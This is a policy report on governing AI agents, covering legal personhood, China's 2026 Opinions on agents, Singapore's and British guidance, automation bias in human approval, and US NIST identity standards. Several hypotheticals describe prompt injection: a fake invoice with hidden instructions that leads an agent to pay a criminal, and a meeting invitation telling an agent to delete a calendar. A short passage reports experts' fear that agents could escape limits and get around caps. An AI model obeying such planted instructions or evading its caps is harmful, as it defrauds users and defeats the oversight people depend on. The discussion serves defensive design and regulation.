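In a 2017 resolution on robotics, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider, in the long run, a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would then be responsible for repairing the damage they caused. More than 150 experts opposed the idea in an open letter the following year. In 2020, the Parliament concluded that AI systems didn't need legal personality.

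Shawn Bayern argued that some American company statutes already allow something close to this idea. A person could set up a limited liability company, put software in charge of its decisions and then withdraw, leaving a company with no human members. Other scholars dispute this reading of the statutes. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose giving advanced AI systems the right to own property, make contracts and sue, so that they would have something to gain from cooperating with people. The proposal is in tension with Kolt's warning that an agent with its own funds would have a conflict of interest with its user.

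The main practical objection, set out by Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant in 2017, is that owners could use an artificial person to avoid liability. If the bicycle maker's agent were a legal person with £5,000 in its account, the supplier might win a judgment for £18,000 and never collect most of it. The bicycle maker would keep the benefit of the agent's good purchases and leave suppliers with the cost of the bad ones.

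Supporters of legal personality can reply that the law could require each agent to hold minimum capital or insurance. An agent with £250,000 of cover might be a safer trading partner than a small company. This answers the objection that an agent's accounts may be empty, but it also weakens the case for personality, because a legislature could require the same insurance from the agent's owner. Many countries require car insurance without having to make cars legal persons. Personality would add more in the rarer case of an agent that keeps trading after its owner has died or, if a company, been dissolved, though someone would still have to make sure the premiums were paid.

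Several American states have moved to rule out legal personhood for AI. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to AI, animals and inanimate objects, and Utah passed a similar law in 2024. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would go further by barring AI systems from owning property or serving as company directors or managers, which would block much of Bayern's route. It would also make owners and users responsible for harm their systems cause.

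## China's 2026 policy on AI agents

China has no dedicated AI law, but it has a national policy on AI agents. On May 8, 2026, three government agencies published the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents. The Opinions call for clear limits on what an agent may decide without its user, but mostly leave others to write them. The policy also supports a government target of wide agent use by 2027.

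### Who issued the Opinions and what force they have

The three agencies are the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet; the National Development and Reform Commission, which handles economic planning; and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. According to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), the agencies define agents as intelligent systems "capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution", which is broad enough to include both a phone assistant and a warehouse robot. In the CAC's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official said that agents' autonomy and extensive permissions bring security risks, including privacy leaks, unauthorized actions and loss of control.

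"Implementation opinions" are policy documents that set priorities for officials and industry. They rank below laws, regulations and formal ministry rules, and they can't create new penalties under China's Administrative Penalty Law. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, in *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, describes a similar document as industrial policy. Wang Xinrui, a lawyer quoted in the policy digest *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, thinks the agent document is aimed at governments, public institutions, state-owned firms and big platform companies, and expects legislation to follow. A state-owned company has strong reasons to follow three national agencies even without the threat of a fine, but a small developer has less reason to.

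The claim that the Opinions became enforceable on July 15, 2026 appears to be a mistake. The full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* contains no effective date, and the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued implementation opinions on standardised application and innovative development* lists only their adoption on May 8. The Interim Measures on humanlike AI services, a separate set of rules, took effect on July 15. According to China Money Network's *China’s New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026), those rules cover services that imitate human traits for sustained emotional interaction, and exclude customer service bots and workplace assistants.

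The confusion is understandable because the companies affected also use the word "agent" for characters that users create and chat with. ByteDance's chatbot app Doubao announced that it would switch off its agent feature on July 15, and Alibaba's Qwen announced similar steps from July 10. *China's new AI rules* (Zhao) also groups developments on AI ethics, agents and humanlike AI under July 2026.

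### Three classes of decision

Point 6 of the Opinions divides decisions into those only the user may make, those an agent may make with the user's authorization, and those an agent may make by itself. Users keep the right to know about an agent's autonomous actions and the final say over them, and an agent must not exceed its authorization.

The Opinions call for clear boundaries between these classes but don't draw them or give examples. They also don't specify whether a regulator, a standards body, the developer or the user should draw them. Suppose a furniture exporter in Ningbo uses an agent in its office. The table shows one plausible way to sort five of the agent's tasks.

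| Action | Likely class | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing shipping prices | Left to the agent | Whether the exporter has a right to see the offers the agent rejected |
| Reordering packing tape every month | Needs authorization | Whether one standing permission covers every order |
| Emailing a price quote to a customer | Needs authorization | Whether the exporter must approve the price or just the task |
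| Permanently deleting old design files | Needs authorization, or reserved for the user | Whether a decision moves up a class if nobody can undo it |
| Signing a bank loan | Reserved for the user | Whether the exporter may choose to delegate it anyway |

The middle class offers little protection if the exporter can authorize everything by ticking a box when it installs the agent. But if the exporter must approve every order of packing tape, the agent saves hardly any work. A limited permission, such as one to buy up to 500 yuan of tape a month from two named suppliers, would avoid both problems, but the Opinions don't require one.

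The right to a final decision raises a similar problem. An action is not really autonomous if the exporter must be told about it in advance and have a chance to stop it. If the exporter is only told afterward, the right works for a draft or a booking with free cancellation, but is of little use for an email that a customer has already read. The most sensible reading may be that only reversible actions belong in the autonomous class, although point 6 does not include this limit.

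Point 6 also protects only users. When the exporter applies for its loan, the bank may have its own agent assess the application. The bank is then the user and has the final say, while the exporter has no rights under point 6 against the bank's agent. An individual borrower would have some protection under China's Personal Information Protection Law, which lets people refuse a decision that has a major effect on them if a company makes it solely by automated means.

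The three classes also omit platforms. In point 6, authorization means the user's permission, so the point wouldn't settle a dispute like the one between Amazon and Perplexity. Point 13 encourages agent platforms to adopt fair rules and user agreements, but it doesn't give a user's agent a right to access someone else's service.

### Two tiers of oversight

Under point 11, the strictness of oversight depends on where people use an agent and how much harm it could do. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the CAC and the relevant regulators decide which uses to permit. They can then require filings, testing and recalls. In lower-risk areas such as entertainment and office work, the Opinions rely on companies to assess their own compliance and report information, and on platform rules and industry self-regulation.

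Filing means submitting documents about a product to a regulator, which China already requires for many public generative AI services. Recalls come from product safety law, which requires carmakers, for example, to repair or take back defective cars. For an agent, a recall could mean disabling it or forcing an update, but the Opinions don't define the term.

The policy doesn't list the sensitive sectors either. Point 3 supports mandatory standards in healthcare, transportation, media and public security, so those are likely candidates. Geopolitechs also expects stricter treatment of agents in finance, government services, the courts and energy, which seems reasonable but is a prediction about how officials will apply the text.

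A general-purpose agent doesn't fit neatly into either tier. The exporter's agent might summarize emails in the morning and pay a supplier in the afternoon. Regulators could put the whole product in the stricter tier, which would be expensive for a tool that people use mostly for email. Or they could regulate only the payment function, but they would need a way to separate it from the rest. This second approach resembles least privilege and would give developers a reason to leave risky functions out of office products.

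Self-regulation in the lower tier has begun. In July the China Internet Association released a pact on how agents handle personal information, whose participants include Baidu, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). On November 4, 20 founding organizations, including Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, launched a broader convention. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists its eight measures, which include security defenses, user protection and faster deployment of agents in manufacturing and commerce. A research institute under the industry ministry led the convention, so the state is more involved than the term "self-regulation" implies.

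Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines for deployment* records guidelines of July 1 for organizations that deploy or use agents based on large models. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes this committee's practice guides as practical guidance rather than binding regulation, so the July guidelines are voluntary if they belong to that series.

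### Registration, records and credit ratings

Point 4 proposes exploring platforms where agents would be registered with a digital identity and a declaration of what they can do. Other parties could look up an agent's developer, deployment, protocols and compliance certificates. If the exporter's agent contacted a shipping company's booking system, the system could check the agent's identity against the register, confirm that its developer had declared it able to make bookings, and then accept or refuse it. Amazon wanted something similar when it asked Perplexity to identify its agent, though mainly so that it could refuse the agent access.

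Part of the technical groundwork followed on June 26, when China's market regulator released the country's first national standard for connecting agents. Cao (2026), in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*, reports that the standard has seven parts, including one on identity codes, and aims to create a single identity system for all agents. The Opinions also promote a Chinese protocol for communication between agents and call for China to play a bigger role in setting international standards, where American efforts are also under way.

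An identity code wouldn't show the shipping company whether the exporter had authorized a particular booking. The register described in point 4 holds information about developers and products, not about what a user has allowed on a given occasion. The shipping company would need separate evidence, such as a signed mandate. A national register would also reduce privacy if officials or companies could link an agent's identity to its user, because the agent's activity can reveal what that person buys, reads and plans. Point 4 doesn't cover who could see such links.

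For important uses, point 7 suggests exploring blockchain and similar technology to make agents' behavior traceable. A blockchain is a shared record in which changes to old entries are easy to detect. If the exporter's agent deleted the wrong files, a good record could show whether the exporter had asked for this, the model had misread the request, or a hidden instruction had caused it. But the technology protects only what has been recorded. If the developer's software logs the deletion but not the web page that prompted it, the record will still be incomplete.

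Point 14 adds voluntary credit ratings, run by industry organizations, for companies in the agent business, such as developers and distribution platforms, but not for individual users. Grounds for a bad rating include abusing the technology, manipulating people into buying things, false advertising and concealing defects. A developer that conceals defects has little reason to volunteer for a rating, so the scheme probably needs outside pressure to work. For example, app stores could require a rating before listing an agent, or state-owned firms could require one before buying it. The Opinions also mention lawful disciplinary action against companies that behave badly, but it's unclear how this would apply to a company that never joined the scheme.

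### Adoption targets and industrial policy

The Opinions implement a broader plan for spreading AI through the economy, the State Council's *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025). That plan set a target for adoption of new smart terminals, agents and similar applications to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Smart terminals are devices such as phones, computers and cars with AI built in. Because the target counts devices and agents together, China could arguably reach it mostly by selling AI phones, even if their owners let agents do little.

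To encourage adoption, the Opinions list 19 application areas in five groups.

- Scientific research has two areas, research itself and support for engineering and software development.
- Industry has five: manufacturing, energy and resources, transportation, farming and finance.
- Consumer uses cover devices and apps, culture and tourism, and commercial services.
- Public welfare covers education, healthcare, employment services and information services.
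- Social governance covers government services, the courts, public safety, city management and public tenders.

Mistakes in several of these areas can do serious harm. The Opinions encourage agents that help doctors with diagnosis, banks with credit assessment and courts with reviewing evidence. Under information services, they include agents for guiding public opinion. These agents are likely candidates for the stricter tier, so the same regulators may have to both promote an agent and decide whether it's safe enough.

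The Opinions also aim to reduce dependence on foreign technology, although less explicitly than some summaries suggest. Point 34 encourages China's open-source communities to make agents work with open-source chips, operating systems and AI models. It doesn't require Chinese chips, but open-source chip designs can still reduce dependence because Chinese manufacturers can use them without a license that a foreign company might later withdraw. Caixin's *China Issues Guidelines to Standardize AI Agent Development* (2026) notes that about two weeks earlier China had blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, a Singapore-based agent company, which also showed China's interest in controlling agent technology.

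### OpenClaw and foreign agents

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can run on their own devices, spread quickly in China in early 2026. China Briefing's *China Agentic AI OpenClaw Boom* (2026) treats its popularity as a sign of a wider shift toward autonomous AI. The Opinions neither name OpenClaw nor ban open-source agents, so claims that the government restricted it need caution. Point 34 encourages open-source work on agents, and Xinhua illustrated a version of its report on the Opinions with a photo of a phone running OpenClaw.

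Point 9 of the Opinions does address risks that matter for a tool like this. It calls for closer security management of extension tools, which are add-ons that give an agent new abilities, and for prompt public warnings about supply chain weaknesses. A malicious add-on could steal the passwords an agent uses, and an agent that runs on a person's own computer may have no company watching for such attacks.

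In July 2026 the Chinese government warned of security risks in older versions of Claude Code, a coding agent made by the American company Anthropic, according to *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks* (Chow, 2026). Anthropic replied that it had never authorized users in China to use the product. The warning is weak evidence about China's general policy on agents, since rivalry with the United States could also explain it.

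### Does China deploy first and govern later?

Geopolitechs, a newsletter on technology policy, sums up the Chinese approach as "deploy first, govern along the way". The structure of the Opinions supports this. Only 10 of the 38 points are in the chapter on security and oversight, while 19 describe where to use agents. The Opinions set a date for the adoption target but list many of the safeguards as things to "explore" or "study".

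The choice of instrument also supports it. In April 2026 the CAC issued binding measures on humanlike AI, and companies began withdrawing features before the rules took effect. A month later it addressed agents, which can spend money and delete files, in a policy document that carries no penalties. The CAC could have written binding rules for agents too, but it decided not to, at least for now.

However, companies that build or deploy agents in China must also follow existing laws on cybersecurity, personal information and consumer protection. Regulators' power to decide which uses to permit in sensitive sectors could also be a serious restriction, since a hospital might have to wait for their approval before using a diagnostic agent. The Opinions' basic principles, as translated by the newsletter Sinocism, call for moving from easy uses to difficult ones, which is more cautious than deploying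 agents everywhere at once.

"Deploy first" therefore seems a fair description of China's policy on office and consumer agents, where the safeguards that followed in 2026 were mainly standards, advice and industry pacts. It may be wrong for hospitals, banks and courts, depending on which uses regulators permit and whether they test agents before or after people start relying on them.

Experts also disagree about how dangerous agents are. According to Geopolitechs, many American experts worry that agents could escape their limits and acquire resources, while many Chinese experts reply that people can always cap an agent's computing power, credit and access, or shut it down. Such caps work well against many problems, but someone has to set them in advance, and a company under pressure to meet an adoption target may prefer loose ones. A cap also does little if an agent finds a way around it,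 which is what worries the American experts.

### Compensation for harm

The Opinions don't specify who must compensate people harmed by an agent. Point 13 encourages platforms and service providers to define rights and responsibilities in their user agreements, but companies usually write those agreements to limit their own liability. Some of the people harmed, such as a customer whose files the exporter's agent leaks, also haven't accepted the agreement.

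General law fills part of the gap. On September 7, the Supreme People's Court issued guidance for lower courts, *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026), under which liability for harm involving AI depends on fault unless a law provides otherwise. To assess fault, judges should consider the system's autonomy, the risk of its use, the precautions its developer took and could have taken, and how far the user could foresee and control the harm. They should also distinguish between open-source and closed models when dividing responsibility.

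The court treats AI in physical products differently. Sun Haoliang, a law professor writing in Legal Daily's *规则转译* (2026), explains that self-driving cars fall under product liability, where the main question is whether the product was defective. Sun contrasts them with generative AI, which mostly produces digital information and doesn't directly injure anyone. An office agent falls between the two because it has no physical body but can still empty a bank account.

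The Hangzhou chatbot ruling suggests that the provider of such an agent would be liable only if it was at fault. The user's claim for 100,000 yuan failed partly because the court treated generative AI as a service, to which fault-based liability applies. Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, reports that Chinese courts now apply this framework to generative AI. However, the Hangzhou case was about wrong information, and a court might treat an unauthorized payment differently.

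Suppose the exporter's agent reads a fake invoice with hidden instructions and sends 60,000 yuan to a criminal. If the criminal can't be found, the exporter will probably sue the developer. Under the fault rule, the exporter must show that the developer was careless, for example by leaving out a common safeguard against prompt injection. If the developer took reasonable precautions, the exporter bears the loss. The exporter can argue that the agent's autonomy left it little control over the payment, while the developer can argue that the exporter chose to allow that autonomy by letting the agent pay invoices without an approval point.

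Evidence may be as hard to obtain as a favorable rule, because the developer probably holds the logs of what the agent read before it paid. The traceable records in point 7 would help, but the Opinions propose them only for important uses, and use in an exporter's office may not qualify.

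## Guidance under existing law in Singapore and the United Kingdom

Neither Singapore nor the United Kingdom has passed a statute on AI agents. Both apply existing law, such as data protection and consumer law, and publish guidance on how companies can use agents without breaking it. Singapore's guidance concentrates on how to build and supervise an agent. The British guidance is mostly about companies' duties to consumers, and the regulators who issue it can impose large fines. Both countries rely on human oversight, which is probably the weakest part of the approach, because people are bad at checking a fast system that is usually right.

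### Singapore's framework

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes Singapore's digital industries, launched the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. Version 1.5 followed on May 20 and drew on feedback from more than 60 companies, according to MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026). The framework is voluntary, but an agent that leaks customers' data can still put its deployer in breach of Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act, which carries heavy fines.

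Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes a four-part structure: limiting risks in advance, making humans accountable, technical controls, and helping users act responsibly. An online shoe shop with customers in Singapore and Britain, for example, might want an agent to handle refund requests. The agent would read the customer's message, look up the order, apply the returns policy, and pay or refuse the refund.

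The shop would first ask whether handling refunds is a suitable job for an agent. The framework's risk factors include how much harm a mistake could do, what sensitive data the agent can reach, whether it can change records or only read them, and whether anyone can undo its actions. Refunds look fairly safe, since the sums are small and the shop can correct most errors. The shop then applies least privilege. It lets the agent read orders but not edit them, and it builds the payment tool to send money only to the card used for the purchase, up to the purchase price. The tool therefore can't carry out instructions hidden in a customer's message to pay someone else. The framework also recommends giving each agent its own identity, linked to a responsible person or department, and having a way to take the agent offline.

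Rahmat Lim & Partners' *IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* says the framework emphasizes that humans are ultimately responsible. Managers, engineers, security staff and the employees who work with the agent should each know what they must do. The shop probably gets the language model from one company and the refund software from another. It also needs clear contracts that say who pays for a mistake, because a voluntary framework can't decide that.

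The technical controls start with testing. The shop should check each tool call as well as the final answer, because the agent might reach a correct answer after looking up the wrong order. The shop should also run the same request several times, because a language model's output can vary. After testing, it can offer the agent to a few customers, keep logs, and set alerts for odd behavior.

Customers should know that they are dealing with an agent, what it can do, and how to reach a person. For employees who use agents in their own work, the January version instead focuses on training and education (Bird & Bird, 2026). Part of the concern is that people lose skills they no longer practice. If the agent handles every routine refund, new employees may never learn what a normal one looks like, which makes them worse at spotting a bad one.

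The May update added more than ten case studies and new advice on systems with several agents, agents supplied by third parties, and automation bias, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies*. The companies involved include Google, PwC, Tencent and Workday. IMDA had asked for examples of responsible deployment, and a company whose agent had failed badly had little reason to volunteer, so the case studies are better as illustrations than as evidence that the framework works.

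### Choosing approval points

Singapore's framework doesn't ask for human approval of everything. It suggests approval points for a few types of action, which the shoe shop could apply like this:

| Reason to stop | Example at the shoe shop |
|---|---|
| High stakes | A customer says that a defective heel caused an injury |
| Hard to undo | The agent is about to delete a customer's account |
| Unusual behavior | The agent approves a fifth refund to one address in a week |
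| A limit set by the user | A refund exceeds S$300 |

A spending limit mostly protects the shop. If the agent wrongly pays an S$80 refund, the shop loses S$80. If it wrongly refuses one, the customer loses the money, and the limit is not triggered because the agent makes no payment. A deployer that chooses approval points by looking only at its own losses will therefore miss many mistakes that hurt other people. The shop could fix this by also sending some refusals to an employee.

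An approval point also has to give the employee a real chance to notice a mistake. The framework recommends short requests with the relevant context instead of long technical logs. For a refund, the request might include the order date, the customer's photo of the fault and the policy clause that applies. But if the language model writes the request, it may repeat its own error. An employee who sees "bought 45 days ago" has no reason to object if the model misread the date. The software should take facts like this directly from the order database.

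Automation bias is people's tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially one that has usually been right. It makes a more reliable agent harder to supervise, since an employee who has seen 500 correct decisions in a row expects the next one to be correct too. The framework's remedies include training people to recognize typical failures, such as an agent relying on an outdated policy, and auditing whether the oversight works. Airport security tests its screeners with software that inserts fake images of weapons into X-ray scans. The shoe shop could likewise mix a few deliberately wrong decisions into the queue and count how many its employee catches.

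### The British regulators' position

On October 30, 2026, the four members of the DRCF published a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy*. The members are the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the data protection regulator (ICO) and the communications regulator Ofcom. The statement covers personal AI agents, which act for consumers, such as Muse. It describes the regulators' work so far, how they will cooperate, and how existing law applies.

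The regulators hold that an agent's autonomy doesn't reduce the responsibility of the company using it. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance published on March 9, says that businesses are responsible for an agent's actions in the same way as for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplies the agent. The ICO takes the same view of data protection. Neely (2026), in *AI agents*, quotes Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, who said in October that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance".

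The CMA's guidance asks businesses to do four things, and one of its own examples is an agent that processes refunds.

- **Tell customers about the agent** if knowing that they are dealing with AI might affect their decisions. The business also shouldn't exaggerate what the agent can do.
- **Train and test the agent to follow consumer law.** British customers can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days of delivery, and they have 30 days to reject faulty goods for a full refund. The shoe shop's agent must not confuse the two, and it must also honor any longer period that the shop has promised.
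- **Monitor its work.** Someone with appropriate experience should regularly review the agent's exchanges with customers.
- **Fix problems quickly**, especially if the agent deals with large numbers of people or with vulnerable customers.

The guidance calls for a "human in the loop". In its examples, this means only regular review, although the phrase could suggest that a person must approve each decision. Reviewing decisions afterwards lets some bad ones reach customers, but it can reveal a pattern that someone approving one refund at a time would miss.

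The guidance isn't legally binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* notes, but the consumer law it explains is. The CMA can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may order it to compensate customers. Other regulators may also have an interest. Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) repeats the DRCF's example of a retail assistant that could concern all four at once. For the shoe shop, that might work as follows:

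| Regulator | Possible problem | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| CMA | The agent refuses refunds that the law requires | 10% of worldwide turnover, or £300,000 if higher |
| ICO | The agent uses customers' personal data unlawfully | 4% of worldwide turnover, or £17.5 million if higher |
| FCA | The agent arranges loans without the necessary permission | No fixed maximum |
| Ofcom | The agent also searches other websites and shows illegal content | 10% of worldwide revenue, or £18 million if higher |

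Since April 2025, the CMA has been able to fine companies for breaching consumer law without first going to court, and it has used this power. *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026) counts 20 investigations by October 2026, with fines of over £11.8 million and redress of over £2.3 million since April 2026. The fines are small compared with the legal maximum, which would be £100 million for a single company with a turnover of £1 billion.

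Financial law may be stricter still. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (November 2026) sets out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. According to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026), technology companies could come under financial regulation as their agents become able to arrange borrowing, facilitate payments and make investment decisions for consumers. Carrying on a regulated financial activity in Britain without permission is a crime, so for some agents existing law works more like a licensing system than like advice.

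### The launch of Muse in Britain

Meta launched Muse in the UK on November 24, 2026. Eight days earlier, the four regulators had written to ministers about their work on personal agents and what they expected of the firms selling them. The CMA (2026) said on launch day that it had spent several weeks discussing the product with Meta, and that Meta had changed its terms and conditions to make them fairer. The discussions are continuing, and the CMA plans to review how Muse works in practice.

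The CMA mainly demands that suppliers of personal agents make their marketing, terms and product's actual behavior match, and that the terms not surprise users about who is responsible if something goes wrong. Users must also be able to control easily what the agent can access and how much it does alone. Under the March guidance, a service that recommends deals should disclose how it ranks them and any links it has with suppliers. This matters for an agent funded by commissions, since disclosure would give the user in Leeds some chance of knowing why the agent preferred a particular hotel in Lisbon.

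The Muse launch is probably the best evidence so far for the British approach. The CMA got Meta to change its terms before the product reached British consumers, without new legislation. But the CMA's statement doesn't specify which terms changed, so outsiders can't judge how much consumers gained.

The CMA also encouraged users to check their permission and approval settings when they sign up and regularly afterward. Together with the ICO, it advised them to find out what an agent can do without asking and whether a permission is for one task or ongoing, and reminded them that they can start with the most limited mode. This advice is sensible, but many people never change default settings, so Meta's choice of defaults may matter more.

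### Can one person approve hundreds of actions an hour?

Suppose that after Christmas the shoe shop receives 300 refund requests an hour, and one employee must approve every decision. That leaves 12 seconds for each, without breaks. If a proper check takes two minutes, the shop needs ten employees, which may be about as many as it would need without the agent.

More time would help, but it wouldn't remove automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct assessment about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figure fell from 82% to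 about 45%. Reading an X-ray is harder than checking a shoe refund, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But these were trained doctors who knew they were taking part in a study, and an employee approving refunds at speed is unlikely to be more careful.

Data from coding agents suggests that people also tire of approving things. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of its permission requests. Most of those requests may have been fine, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published a month earlier, is more informative. New users let the agent work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem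 to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which may be a better use of their attention. The study describes people who chose their own settings and mostly understood the work, so it is weaker evidence about employees who have to approve whatever appears on their screen.

A person who can't properly check an agent may still be blamed for its mistakes. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) takes its title from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, who compared such people to the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. It describes a 2026 interview study of workers in healthcare, finance and management who had to explain and defend decisions that AI systems had made. The study had only 16 participants, so it can't show how common this is. An essay on AIhub similarly argues that the myth of AI autonomy depends on hidden human labor and exposes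 the workers who do it to liability. Singapore's call for human accountability could make this worse if companies apply it carelessly. At the shoe shop, the accountable person should be the manager who decided that one employee could approve 300 refunds an hour.

Under British data protection law, as amended by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated unless a human was meaningfully involved in it. If such a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, the person concerned can contest it and ask for human intervention. A refused loan probably meets that threshold, though a refused refund for shoes may not. A lender whose employee clicks "approve" every 12 seconds would struggle to argue that the employee was meaningfully involved.

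One person can't meaningfully approve hundreds of actions an hour unless the actions are trivial. A more realistic system would apply hard limits to every refund and send only the risky cases to the employee. If 15 of the 300 requests each hour need approval, the employee has four minutes for each. A second employee could check a random 5% of all decisions afterward.

This still lets some mistakes through. If the agent wrongly refuses 2% of requests, or six an hour, and the second employee checks a 5% sample, about 20 customers on average would be wrongly refused before the employee found one of them, which would take a little over three hours. A shoe shop can tolerate this because it can find the other customers in its logs and pay them. It would be much less tolerable for an agent that deletes medical records.

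### Unclear liability and consent

Companies accept that existing law applies to agents, but many complain that they can't tell how. The DRCF has collected their views through an innovation hub since October 2025 and published the main lessons in April 2026 (DRCF, 2026). MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026) reports that autonomous systems are making liability, consent and user control less clear, and that firms want regulators to coordinate. According to Wiggin, firms also told the regulators that they would prefer duties based on what a system does and how autonomous it is, rather than rules that simply divide software into "agentic" and "non-agentic".

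Several companies can share responsibility for one agent, which the DRCF calls the "many hands problem". If the shoe shop's agent misapplies the 30-day rule, the cause could be the language model, the refund software built around it or the policy document the shop uploaded. The regulators say that "my agent did it" is no defense. They also suggest a rough division of labor in which model providers help with monitoring and emergency controls, companies that build systems on those models adapt the controls to the setting, and deployers oversee the agent in operation.

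This means the customer and the regulator can go to the shop without first working out which component failed. It leaves open whether the shop can recover the money from its suppliers. A large retailer can negotiate that in its contracts, but a small one usually has to accept the supplier's standard terms, and may then carry the whole risk of a fault it couldn't see or fix.

The regulators' answer, that companies are responsible for their agents, helps less with consent because it doesn't determine whether the user agreed. Suppose a user allows a personal agent to "manage my shopping", and three months later the agent ticks a box that lets a retailer share the user's address with advertisers. UK data protection law requires consent to be specific and informed, and a months-old general permission seems unlikely to qualify. But the retailer may not have known that an agent ticked the box. CMS's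 *AI shopping agents* describes the application of UK consumer law to such agents as uncertain and untested.

The ICO may eventually provide firmer rules on data protection. Neely reports that in October 2026 it opened a six-week call for evidence on agents, which it plans to use for guidance and a statutory code. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, courts must take the ICO's statutory codes into account where they are relevant. A code on agents would therefore have more force than the CMA's guidance, though breaching it wouldn't automatically be unlawful.

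## US standards for agent identity and authorization

When an order arrives at an online shop, the retailer often can't tell whether a person or an agent sent it, or what the user had allowed the agent to do. Technical standards could help with both problems. In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, started a program on standards for agents. Much of the technology already exists and suits agents that work inside one company. It is harder to apply on the open internet, where Comet and Muse operate, and NIST has left open-internet use for later.

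### The initiative and what NIST has published since

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on February 17. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists three lines of work: helping industry develop standards while strengthening US leadership in international standards bodies, supporting open-source protocols for agents, and advancing research on agent security and identity. FDD's *Eyeing China's Growth, NIST Launches New Standards Initiative for AI Agents* (2026) treats the initiative as part of the competition with China.

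NIST began in January by requesting information on securing agents, with responses due by March 9. A group at the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, responded (*OIDF responds to NIST on AI agent security*, 2026). A separate concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), appeared on February 5. It consists largely of questions, such as whether an agent's identity should outlast a single task and how an agent can prove its authority for a particular action. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

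The most concrete result so far is a set of guidelines for protecting tokens, the digital passes that programs use to get into online services. NIST (2026) finalized the guidelines on September 15. They cover how federal agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens, as Jadhav (2026) explains in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*. NIST also published blog posts on agent identity in August and October, the second titled *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

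Other documents from the autumn deal with security more broadly. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. On November 9 NIST released a draft classification of attacks on agents, open for comment until December 18. These documents use "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI" because in September President Trump ordered agencies to change the term, as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

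The identity project is still at an early stage. The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that runs it, has released a summary of the comments and an online resource hub. But in November its project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still had an open call for comments and no project description. NIST eventually plans to publish a practice guide based on working examples it builds from commercial products.

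### How delegated access works

The main standard under consideration is OAuth 2.0, which dates from 2012 and lets a program use part of someone's account without their password. Anyone who has allowed a phone app to view their online calendar has probably used it.

Suppose Maria wants an agent to find a free hour next week for a client meeting. The agent may read her calendar but not delete anything.

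1. Maria signs in to her firm's authorization server, the system that grants programs access. The agent never sees her password.
2. The server shows her that the agent is requesting permission to read her calendar, and she agrees.
3. The server issues the agent a token. It carries a digital signature, which makes tampering detectable, and expires after ten minutes.
4. The agent sends the token to the calendar service along with its request.
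5. The service checks the signature, the expiry time and whether the token covers this action. It then returns the events and logs the request under both the agent's name and Maria's.

If a meeting invitation contains hidden instructions to delete everything, the agent may well try to follow them, but the service will reject the request because the token only allows reading. Like the limits on the shoe shop's refund tool, this limit holds even when the model follows malicious instructions.

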